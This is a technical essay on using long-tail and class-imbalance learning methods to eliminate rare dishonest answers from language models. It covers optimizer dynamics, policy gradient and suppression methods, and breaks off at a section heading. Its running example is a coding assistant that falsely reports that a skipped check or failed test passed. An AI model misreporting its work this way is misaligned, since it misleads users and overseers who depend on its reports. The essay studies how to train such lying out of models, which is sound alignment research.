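# Long-tail and class-imbalance learning as a guide to removing rare dishonest outputs from language models

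## Rare classes and rare dishonest answers

Long-tailed learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. Collections of wildlife photographs and records of medical findings or factory defects follow this pattern. A model trained on such data usually does well on the common classes (the head) and badly on the rare ones (the tail). Remedies include giving rare examples more weight during training and searching for examples that the model gets wrong.

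Language models have a problem that looks similar, because training can make their dishonest answers rare without eliminating them. An answer is dishonest when it asserts or implies something that the model's own evidence or reasoning contradicts, as when a coding assistant sees a failed test in its log and tells the user that the test passed. A false claim made in ignorance is only an error, and most writing on the "long tail" of language models concerns errors. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly and then fill the gap with fluent falsehoods. More knowledge would correct those errors, but it wouldn't stop a model from lying, since a model that lies already has the knowledge.

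### A classifier and its long tail

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A standard long-tailed test for classifiers is ImageNet-LT, which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) sampled from the much larger ImageNet collection in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. It has 115,800 images in 1,000 classes, with 1,280 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The test set has the same number of images from each class, so good results on common classes cannot make up for failures on rare ones.

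For every image the network computes one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

Training usually measures how wrong the network is with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the first of the three classes is correct, the loss is 0.41. If the third is correct, it is 2.41. A gradient step then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss pulls the correct class's score up with strength $1 - p_y$ and pulls every other class's score down with strength equal to that class's probability. When the third class is correct, the upward pull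 on its score is 0.91, and the downward pulls on the other two are 0.665 and 0.245.

Training minimises the average loss over all images, so in ImageNet-LT the largest class carries 256 times the weight of the smallest. Liu and colleagues trained a plain ten-layer network on the dataset and got 40.9% accuracy on classes with more than 100 images, 10.7% on those with 20 to 100, and 0.4% on those with fewer than 20. These figures are out of date, but recent work such as *LIFT+* (2025) keeps the same three groups. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) started from a network whose loss already corrected for class frequency, froze everything but the final layer, and retrained that layer on batches with equal numbers of images from each class. Accuracy on the rarest group rose from 38.21% to 45.13%,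 while overall accuracy fell from 51.01% to 49.37%.

### A language model as a policy

A language model also ends in a softmax, but its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, samples one from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model is therefore a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

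The link to long-tailed classification is quite literal for single words. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) treats next-token prediction as classification with a heavy tail of rare tokens. Models now choose among more than 100,000 tokens. A lie fits this framing less well because no single token or class represents it. Thousands of differently worded answers can make the same false claim, and the probability that a model lies on a prompt is the sum of all their probabilities.

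Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that the trainer supplies. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as before, applied token by token, with the next token of the target as the correct class. Because probabilities must sum to one, all other answers lose probability in total, though an answer that resembles the target may gain. The trainer has to supply good answers but doesn't need examples of dishonest ones.

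Policy-gradient training works on answers that the model itself produces. The trainer samples an answer, a grader (a person, a reward model or a classifier) gives it a reward $r$, and the update follows

$$(r - b)\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $b$ is a baseline, typically the average reward. An answer that beats the average becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out the catch. A bad answer gets a direct push downwards only if the model happens to sample it. Otherwise its probability falls only indirectly, because other answers rise or because the model generalises from similar bad answers that did turn up.

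### Two models that lie equally often

Suppose that two coding assistants each lie an average of 0.9 times per 1,000 answers. Model A lies only in a rare context. One prompt in 1,000 asks it to confirm a check that it skipped, and in 90% of those cases it claims to have done the check. Model B lies with probability 0.09% on every prompt, so its lies are rare outputs in ordinary contexts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines terms for telling the two apart. It starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt shows the behaviour in question, and uses it to define three measures of risk. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of $n$ prompts gets a single answer. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among those prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share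 of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The table applies these definitions to models A and B. Its numbers are calculated from the set-up above, not measured in an experiment.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of a lie | 90% on 1 prompt in 1,000, zero elsewhere | 0.09% on every prompt |
| Lies per 1,000 answers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Aggregate risk over 1,000 random prompts | 59% | 59% |
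| Worst-query risk over 10,000 random prompts | 90%, almost certainly | 0.09% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0.1% of prompts | none |
| Expected lies in 100 new answers to a prompt that has just drawn one | 90 | 0.09 |

A tester who samples one answer to each random prompt and counts the lies cannot tell the two models apart, no matter how many prompts they use. They can tell them apart almost immediately by sampling again from a prompt that produced a lie.

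With model A, the trainer has to find the prompts that usually draw lies. A trainer who samples one answer to each of 100 such prompts can expect about 90 lies to make less likely and 10 honest answers to make more likely, and can then give those prompts extra weight in training. Model B's lies are scattered across ordinary prompts at a rate of about one in 1,111 answers, so the trainer has to look for unusual answers instead of special prompts. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between their method and red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. They train a proposal model, a second language model that learns to produce bad answers to whatever prompts it receives, so that the trainer can lower the probability of those answers in the main model.

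Real models probably sit somewhere between A and B. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, below 1%, and that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts with the largest probabilities. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 5,000 prompts that tried to trick it into giving harmful help. Three automatic judges, voting by majority, found no harmful answers on 2,607 prompts and only harmful answers on 5. The other 2,388 fell in between, and among the milder half of those, 39% had produced exactly one harmful answer in 64. These counts measure harm, so they don't give a rate for lying. A count of zero also doesn't show that the probability is zero, since model B would give 64 answers without a lie on 94%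 of prompts.

### Three differences from the image problem

A model should learn to predict a tail class but stop producing a rare lie. In *PVminerLLM2* (2026), a language model learns to tag text with codes, some of them very rare, and each training example gets a weight based on the inverse frequency of its rarest code. This gives the model a stronger signal to produce the rare codes. Weighting examples of lying in the same way, with the lies as targets, would make the model lie more, so the weight has to go on an honest answer or on a penalty for the lie.

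Long-tail learning maps easily onto model A. The rare prompts correspond to tail-class images and the honest answer to the label, so the problem is again to learn something that rarely appears in the data. Model B is harder to map. Its honest answers already have a combined probability of 99.91% on every prompt. Treated as one class, they give a cross-entropy loss of about 0.0009, so training to raise their probability further has almost no loss left to reduce.

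Classifiers and language models also use their probabilities differently. In the three-class example above, a classifier always reports the first class, so the class at 9% never appears and does no harm. A policy that samples from the same probabilities emits the 9% option 9% of the time. Model B's most likely answer can be honest on every prompt, which would be a perfect score for a classifier, but a million sampled answers will still contain about 900 lies. An operator could in principle avoid this by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, but language models in use commonly sample.

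Testing only a model's single most likely answer can therefore mislead. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that under repeated sampling, every leading method for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, still leaked information. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that greedy safety checks underestimate risk by more as models become more capable, a stronger claim that model B does not establish by itself. Gupta and colleagues sampled at random to find their hard prompts but evaluated the fine-tuned models with greedy decoding. Their main result, a fall in successful attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, is therefore good evidence about failures like model A's but little evidence about answers that the model gives one time in a thousand.

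Finally, a long-tail dataset already contains its tail examples, while a trainer has to generate a rare lie before training against it. The smallest classes in ImageNet-LT have only five photographs each, but these are labeled, and a trainer can count, copy or weight them. Collecting five lies from model B takes about 5,600 answers on average, and a grader has to check every one. Model A takes just as many if the trainer draws prompts at random, but little more than one answer per lie once the trainer knows which prompts produce the lies. Lies also become harder to collect as training succeeds, because the examples come from the model being trained.

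### Has anyone tested this on dishonesty?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether long-tailed learning methods remove a language model's own rare lies. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found none, but they did not cover forums or blogs.

The closest explicit transfer is by Gupta and colleagues, who apply hard-example mining to prompts that draw harmful answers. The method comes from computer vision, where it concentrates training on the images a network currently gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues approach the problem from reinforcement learning and measure toxic words and low reward-model scores. Either method could replace its current judge with an honesty grader, but to recognise a lie, that grader would need to know what evidence the model had, whereas a swear word is recognisable from the answer alone.

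Other work combines class imbalance and deception in detection problems. In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to detect lies in messages from Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, where fewer than 5% of messages are labelled deceptive. The classifier treats lies as an ordinary tail class to predict. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods that extract truth scores from a language model, using training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences are safe. A better detector would help a trainer find and grade rare lies, but it would take a separate experiment to show whether the model then stops telling them.

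## Why rare classes are learned late

No direct test of long-tail methods against rare lies is available, so the case for using them depends on how they work. That explanation starts with why networks learn rare classes slowly.

Each class contributes to the average loss and its gradient in proportion to its share of the data. A class with 0.1% of the examples therefore contributes a thousandth as much to each update as it would if the network trained on that class alone.

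### How a small share slows learning

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a deliberately oversimplified problem. Each class $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the data, its own single parameter $w_k$ and its own loss, $\frac{1}{2}w_k^2$. The best value of every parameter is zero, so $w_k$ also measures the error on its class. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies this error by the same factor at every step, and after $t$ steps it has become

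$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t \, w_k^{(0)}$$

The table is for a case where the most common class has 10% of the data. It shows how many steps the error takes, according to the formula, to fall below 1% of its starting value.

| Share of the data | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 19$ | $\alpha = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 1 | 44 | never |
| 1% | 459 | 44 | 22 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 459 | 241 | 182 |

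A larger step size speeds up learning on the rare classes, but too large a step makes the error on the common class diverge. At $\alpha = 10$, the 10% class reaches its best value in a single step. Above 10, each step overshoots that value, and above 20 the overshoot is larger than the error it was meant to correct, so the error grows without limit. Even at $\alpha = 20$, the 0.1% class loses only 2% of its remaining error per step. Early stopping makes the delay worse. If training stops after 44 steps at $\alpha = 10$, the 1% class is almost fully learned, but the 0.1% class still has 64% of its original error.

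Sign descent avoids the problem by moving every parameter a fixed distance in whichever direction lowers the loss. The share $\pi_k$ changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so all three classes improve at the same speed. But the parameters end up hovering around their best values instead of settling on them. Adam, which is used to train most language models, behaves similarly. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradient is always tiny still takes steps of normal size.

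Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of this for a softmax classifier in which every class has its own distinct input. Under continuous-time gradient descent, the loss on class $k$, whose share of the data is $\pi_k$, falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, so a class 100 times rarer needs 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate independent of the class's share.

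### What happens in real networks

The same pattern appeared when Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on Wikipedia text. They divided the data by token frequency into ten groups of about equal size, ranging from a few very common tokens to many rare ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step, made little or no progress on the rare groups. After 15,000 steps, its loss on the rarest tenth of the data was still higher than before training. Adam made progress on all ten groups.

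To check that imbalance was responsible, the researchers made an imbalanced version of MNIST, an easy image dataset of handwritten digits with about 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They copied images, added a small barcode to the corner of each copy, and treated every combination of digit and barcode as a new class. This added 10,240 classes of 5 images each, which together made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. The barcodes were not hard to read, because gradient descent reached negligible error within 200 steps when it trained on the barcoded images alone. Every update used the whole dataset, so the failure did not come from small batches missing the rare classes. In a separate test on the last layer of a small transformer, sign descent did about as well as Adam.

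Gradient descent eventually learns the rare classes. On a small linear model it fitted every class, although the loss on the rarest ones took 1,000 steps to drop below its starting value. Kunstner and colleagues describe this as a problem of early training, but on large models early training can last a very long time.

Imbalance alone is also not enough to cause the delay. On imbalanced datasets built with nearly orthogonal inputs, meaning that the examples had almost no features in common, gradient descent fitted rare and common classes equally fast. A step that improved the prediction for one example hardly changed the others. A common class has an advantage only when its examples resemble each other, because each one then helps the network learn the rest. The exception for nearly orthogonal inputs is unlikely to help with dishonesty, because a prompt asking about a skipped check looks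 almost the same as one asking about a completed check.

Later work disputes how much of Adam's advantage over SGD comes from imbalance. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that the advantage persists without a heavy-tailed vocabulary, and that the effect of imbalance depends on architecture and training choices. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter model and found that well-tuned SGD could match Adam when batches were small. SGD had extra difficulty with rare tokens only when batches were large, whereas Adam's gap between frequent and rare tokens was wider when batches were small. Both optimizers learned frequent tokens faster in every setting, so Adam reduces the delay in learning rare tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

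For language models, the delay shows up in the average loss because rare tokens together make up a large part of any text. A delay in unlearning rare lies would show up much less. Model A lies on 90% of the prompts about skipped checks, but only one in 1,000 of its prompts is of this kind. Its average loss could therefore look excellent even if it had barely improved on those prompts.

### When the rare class gets worse first

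A classifier can also get worse at recognizing a rare class at the start of training. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) trained a classifier on two classes, with 60 examples of the common class for every example of the rare one. During the first pass through the data, recall (the share of a class's examples that the classifier labels correctly) rose to 100% on the common class and fell to zero on the rare one. They call this the minority initial drop.

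The cause is a conflict between the two classes' gradients. Let $g_r$ be the rare class's contribution to the gradient and $g_c$ the common class's. A small step of size $\eta$ along their sum changes the rare class's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\theta), \qquad C = \frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss falls only if $1 + C\cos\theta$ is positive. When the gradients are equally long, this holds at any angle short of 180 degrees. When the common gradient is 60 times longer, it fails at about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict makes the rare class worse. The rare class starts to improve only after the network has learned the common class well enough for that class's gradient to shrink.

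Francazi and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the two gradients to equal length before adding them. The drop disappeared, and after about 200 passes through the data the rescaled version had beaten the best result that ordinary gradient descent achieved in 3,500. They saw similar behaviour across several networks and datasets. Rescaling did not work with small batches, however, because a batch with only a few rare examples gives a poor estimate of the rare gradient's direction, and rescaling changes only its length. Batches with equal numbers from each class did prevent the drop.

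They also point out that $C$, the ratio of the gradients, matters rather than the number of examples as such. $C$ is close to the ratio of example counts at the start of training, but the two diverge later. A class can also fall behind because its examples are harder, or because the network has already learned them and they produce almost no gradient. This matters a great deal for a language model that is already mostly honest.

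### From rare classes to rare prompts

Suppose model A undergoes supervised fine-tuning on data in which one prompt in 1,000 concerns a skipped check, and the target answer admits that the check was skipped. In the other prompts the check took place, so the honest answer confirms it. The two kinds of prompt push the model towards opposite answers through mostly the same parameters. These conditions produce a minority initial drop.

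Whether a drop would happen depends on how much the model still has to learn from the common prompts. The following estimate is a derivation, not a published result. It treats each answer as a choice between confirming and admitting, and assumes that gradient length is proportional to the cross-entropy pull, $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target answer. Model A admits a skipped check 10% of the time, so the pull on each rare prompt is 0.9, or 0.0009 averaged over all the data. If the model already confirms completed checks 99% of the time, the common prompts contribute about 0.01. The common gradient is then 11 times longer than the rare one, and the model at first lies more on the rare prompts if the angle between the two gradients exceeds about 95 degrees. If the model confirms completed checks 99.99% of the time, the common gradient is only about a ninth as long as the rare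 one, and the common prompts can't cause a drop.

So an assistant that already handles ordinary prompts honestly may have less of a problem here than a classifier trained from scratch. But fine-tuning also teaches tone, formatting and how confident to sound. The model learns these mostly from ordinary prompts, whose gradients don't vanish just because it already answers them honestly. Data full of brisk, reassuring status reports could make a false "all tests passed" more likely before the rare corrections had much effect. A trainer could check for this by measuring the lie rate on skipped-check prompts throughout the run and seeing whether it rises before it falls.

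Model B lies with probability 0.09% on every prompt. Its lies disappear slowly because that probability is already so small, not because they occur in a rare context that gets little training.

### Does Adam protect a rare context?

The toy problem overstates the delay for rare tokens because developers mostly use Adam or a similar optimizer. Each token has its own row of parameters in the model's output layer. A rare token's row receives mostly small gradients, and Adam compensates by taking larger steps there.

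A rare kind of prompt has no such row. Its examples pass through the same weights as everything else, and in a shared weight the common prompts dominate both the gradient and the running average that Adam divides by. Adam divides both contributions by the same number, so if the common prompts supply 1,000 times as much of the gradient before the division, they still do afterwards. Adam can help only if some parameters respond mainly to the rare prompts. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this might happen in the intermediate layers, where the gradients of a filter that detects a particular feature could reflect how common the feature is. A language model may or may not have an internal feature for skipped checks.

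Experiments suggest that Adam protects rare classes less in hidden layers. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon splits the matrix's update into independent directions and makes them all the same size, so a direction that serves a few rare facts moves as far as one that serves common facts. On a knowledge task with a heavy-tailed distribution, both optimizers learned the common facts well, but Muon learned the rare ones better. In the paper's theoretical model, Muon learned all classes evenly, whereas the balance under Adam depended on how the model represented the inputs. In a 160-million-parameter language model, Muon reduced the validation loss from 3.92 to 3.57. Applying it only to the layers thought to store facts gave nearly all of that benefit, with a loss of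 3.59. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that small transformers trained on simple stories learned both rare and frequent tokens faster with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

These results concern facts and tokens. They suggest that the choice of optimizer could affect how soon a model learns to answer honestly in a rare context, but nobody in these studies trained a model to be honest.

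### Small batches and reinforcement learning

Small batches make Adam compensate less for rarity, even for a parameter used only in the rare context. The figures here are again derived. Suppose such a parameter receives a gradient $g$ in one of every $N$ batches and zero in the rest. The root mean square of its gradients is about $g/\sqrt{N}$ if Adam's running average covers several of the batches with a gradient. Adam divides by this value, so the parameter takes a step of about $\sqrt{N}$ times the learning rate once every $N$ batches, or $1/\sqrt{N}$ of a normal step on average. With 8 prompts per batch and one relevant prompt in 1,000, $N$ is about 125. Plain gradient descent would move the parameter 125 times more slowly than one with a steady gradient, and Adam about 11 times more slowly. If every batch were large enough to include the rare prompt, Adam would remove the difference almost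 completely.

*Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the square of a rare large gradient stays in Adam's denominator for many steps and keeps later updates small. The paper shows that, in a simple two-outcome model, expected progress per step shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the length of Adam's memory.

Adam's memory can also be too short. The setting $\beta_2$ controls its length, which is about 1,000 steps at the usual default of 0.999 and about 20 steps at 0.95. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that a short memory can leave a rare token's predicted probability permanently below its true frequency, and that lowering the learning rate doesn't help. The token's score gets a large upward push when the token is the correct answer and a small downward push on every other step.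 Adam's denominator is largest just after the token appears, which shrinks the upward push. It then decays, which enlarges the downward pushes.

The size of the bias depends on

$$\kappa = \frac{1 - \beta_2}{qB}$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency and $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch. This is the average gap between appearances measured in units of Adam's memory. If the token turns up at regular intervals, Kar's formula gives it 77% of its correct probability when $\kappa$ is 1 and 22% when $\kappa$ is 5. Random arrivals make the bias worse when $\kappa$ is large. In a small language model trained on synthetic data, with $\beta_2$ at 0.95, rare tokens received about 7% of their correct probability on a logarithmic average. At 0.999 the figure was 94%, which was as close as the experiment could measure.

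Kar suggests that many tokens could fall into the biased range during fine-tuning, where batches are small, but tested only small synthetic problems. Words used in honest admissions, such as "failed" or "skipped", are not rare. The danger for honesty is more indirect, because occasional strong corrections on skipped-check prompts, separated by many weak pushes towards confirming, follow the same pattern as a rare token's gradients. With small batches, lengthening the optimizer's memory or increasing the batch size would be safer than lowering the learning rate.

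Policy-gradient training changes the competition between prompts. Suppose the reward depends only on honesty and the baseline is the average reward for the same prompt. If every sampled answer to an ordinary prompt is honest, then $r - b = 0$ for each answer and the prompt contributes no gradient. Model A's skipped-check prompts would be the only source of updates, so common prompts could not outweigh them. They would still be scarce, since only about 6% of batches with 64 prompts would contain one. In practice trainers also reward helpfulness and correctness, which brings the competition back. The optimizer experiments above all trained models on next tokens or image labels, so we can only infer from how the optimizers work how much of Adam's protection remains under reinforcement learning.

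### Weight decay and rare tokens

Weight decay is a standard training technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Rare examples counteract this pull less often than common ones. In the toy problem, if each parameter's best value is 1 and the loss includes a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w_k^2$, the parameter settles at $\pi_k/(\pi_k + \lambda)$. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the parameter reaches 91% of its best value for a class with 10% of the data, 50% for a class with 1%, and 9% for a class with 0.1%. Longer training doesn't close this gap, though it does overcome the delay under gradient descent.

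In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) found a similar effect in language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on film reviews. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the toy problem's exact figures don't carry over. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. A second loss that gave every distinct token equal weight rose from 0.066 to 0.163, so a trainer who watched only the ordinary loss would have missed most of the damage.

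A weight decay of 1 is very strong, though. At 0.1, the token-balanced loss was only 0.070. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With the learning-rate schedule that Pinto and colleagues used, 10,000 steps at a decay of 1 would shrink a weight that received no gradient by about 22%. A fine-tuning run of the same length, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, would shrink it by about 0.1%. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to erase a rare honesty correction in a short fine-tuning run like that, though it might in a long pretraining run.

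## Why a rare answer shrinks more and more slowly

A model with a single prompt is enough to show why model B's lies, which make up only 0.09% of its answers, would disappear slowly. This simpler model lies with probability $p$ and otherwise answers honestly, and one trainable number, $z$, sets that probability:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When $z$ is 0, the model lies half the time. It lies 1% of the time at $z = -4.6$, 0.1% at −6.9, and 0.01% at −9.2. Each tenfold cut in a small lie rate therefore requires lowering $z$ by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The training method determines how much each step changes $z$. All calculations with this model are derivations, not published findings, except for results credited to named papers.

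### How hard each method pushes

Supervised fine-tuning on an honest answer minimises $-\log(1-p)$. The slope of this loss with respect to $z$ is $p$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers $z$ by $\eta p$. At a lie rate of 0.1%, each step lowers $z$ by only $0.001\eta$.

Policy-gradient training with a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for a lie maximises the average reward, $1-p$. Its push on $z$ is $p(1-p)$, which is almost the same when $p$ is small. With the average reward as the baseline, a sampled lie falls short by $1-p$ and pushes $z$ down by $(1-p)^2$. An honest answer beats the average by $p$ and pushes $z$ down by $p^2$. Weighting each by how often it turns up gives

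$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

At a lie rate of 0.1%, 99.9% of this push comes from sampled lies. Each one pushes at nearly full strength, but the model rarely produces one.

Direct suppression takes a lie the trainer already has and lowers its log-probability, $\log p$. The slope of $\log p$ is $1-p$, so the push approaches 1 as the lie becomes rarer. Zhao and colleagues add such a term, with weight $\alpha$, to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the one-prompt model, the combined push is $(p + \alpha)(1-p)$, which stays close to $\alpha$ however rare the lie becomes.

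### Ten times as long for each tenfold cut

A change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. For small $p$, supervised fine-tuning and policy gradient therefore reduce the lie rate at a speed of about $\eta p^2$. One factor of $p$ comes from the weak push, and the other from the flatness of the sigmoid at low probabilities. The solution is

$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 + \eta p_0 t}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting lie rate and $t$ counts training steps. Direct suppression reduces the rate at a speed of about $\eta p$, which gives exponential decay, $p(t) \approx p_0 e^{-\eta t}$.

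The table shows how much training each method needs for successive cuts, in units of $1/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of steps is ten times the entry. The figures come from the exact equations, so they differ slightly from the approximations.

| Fall in lie rate | Supervised fine-tuning on an honest answer | Policy gradient | Direct suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 90% | 2.5 | 95 | 92 |
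| 90% to 10% | 13 | 27 | 13 |
| 10% to 1% | 92 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 902 | 905 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,002 | 9,005 | 2.3 |

Once the lie rate is low, supervised fine-tuning and policy gradient behave almost identically, and each further tenfold cut takes ten times as long as the last. The starting rate also matters less and less. After 1,000 units of training, models that began with lie rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% reach about 0.099%, 0.091% and 0.05%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples a model already handles well, would slow the decline further.

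Cutting the lie rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the average reward only from 0.9990 to 0.9999, so a trainer watching the reward curve would probably conclude that training had finished. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small experiment, where the rate of bad outputs fell quickly under ordinary reinforcement learning and then levelled off.

### When the model nearly always lies

Policy gradient is also weak when lies are very common. At a lie rate of 99%, supervised fine-tuning on an honest answer pushes on $z$ with a strength of 0.99, while policy gradient's push is 0.0099, which is 100 times less. Policy gradient uses only answers the model produces, and only one in 100 of those is honest. The lies provide little push because they are so common that their reward is almost exactly average. Direct suppression is about as weak, with a push of $1-p$, or 0.01.

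On model A's skipped-check prompts, where the lie rate is 90%, training on an honest target gives a gradient ten times as large as policy gradient does. A trainer who has found these prompts would therefore do well to start by supplying honest answers, though the advantage is gone by the time the lie rate falls to a few percent.

The wait can be much longer when there are more than two answers. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran policy gradient on three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. These could stand for a frank admission, a vague half-truth that the grader almost accepts, and an outright lie. When the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best answer within 100 steps. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moved towards the second-best answer and took more than 7,000 steps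 to get away from it. A model trained for honesty could get stuck on the half-truth in the same way.

Reusing old samples can avoid this detour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analysed a version of policy gradient that takes $S$ training steps before drawing new answers from the updated model. Each stage moves the model towards a fixed target, the old answers weighted by reward, so the second-best answer's early gains are less self-reinforcing. If the best of $K$ answers starts with a small probability $x$, ordinary policy gradient can be stuck for at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. A suitable $S$ cuts this to at most the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For three answers and $x = 1\%$, that is 10,000 steps against about 460, ignoring constants. For two answers, the formulas show no such advantage. Old samples don't help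 with the last rare lies either, because Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed $S$, the remaining shortfall in reward eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

### The danger of a push that never fades

The loss in supervised fine-tuning cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero. Under direct suppression, $\log p$ has no lower limit as $p$ approaches zero, and $z$ keeps falling at the same rate long after the lie has become too rare to matter.

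In the one-prompt model this does no harm, since a $z$ of −100 means that the model never lies. In a language model, the weights that determine $z$ also determine the scores of other answers. Suppose that on another prompt, where the tests did pass, the model truthfully says "all tests passed" 99% of the time, and that a tenth of every change in $z$ spills over to the score of that statement. Starting from a lie rate of 1%, 100 units of direct suppression would lower $z$ by about 100 and the true statement's score by about 10, which would reduce the true statement's probability from 99% to less than 0.5%. Stopping after 5 units would cut the lie rate to 0.007% and leave the true statement at 98%. Supervised fine-tuning for 100 units would lower $z$ by only 0.7, which would barely affect the true statement but would only halve the lie rate.

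Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied this problem in unlearning, where direct suppression goes by the name of gradient ascent. They proved for a simple logistic model, with training examples that have little in common, that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps. In their experiments with a language model, the output often turned to gibberish. Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), multiplies the push by

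$$W = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_0^\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability of the unwanted answer and $\beta$ is a setting. The weight is 1 at the start and fades as the answer becomes rarer than it was originally. The parameters then drift only logarithmically.

In the one-prompt model with $\beta = 1$ and an original lie rate of 1%, NPO takes about 5.7 units to cut the rate to 0.1% and another 46 to cut it to 0.01%. That is far less than the 900 and 9,000 units that policy gradient takes, but the slowdown returns because NPO's weight is proportional to $p$, which brings back the missing factor of $p$. Any method whose push vanishes along with the lie will slow down. A constant push avoids the slowdown, but someone has to decide when to stop.

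### Batches without a lie

The equations so far use the expected push, as if the trainer could sample infinitely many answers at every step. Suppose instead that each step uses 1,024 answers. At a lie rate of 0.01%, the chance that none of them is a lie is $0.9999^{1024}$, or about 90%. The chance is 36% at a lie rate of 0.1% and 99% at 0.001%. If the baseline is the batch's average reward, a batch with no lies produces no update.

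When a batch contains one lie, the push is about $1/1{,}024$, ten times the expected 0.0001. The average speed is therefore unchanged, but progress comes in occasional jumps, and most of the batches the trainer generates and grades produce no push.

Each tenfold cut in the rate of lying also takes the same number of sampled lies. With batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 1, each sampled lie lowers $z$ by about one thousandth, so the drop of 2.3 needed for a tenfold cut takes about 2,360 lies. Collecting them takes around 920,000 answers as the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 9.2 million as it falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. A larger learning rate would reduce these numbers but cause bigger jumps in $z$.

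### Can rescaling restore the push?

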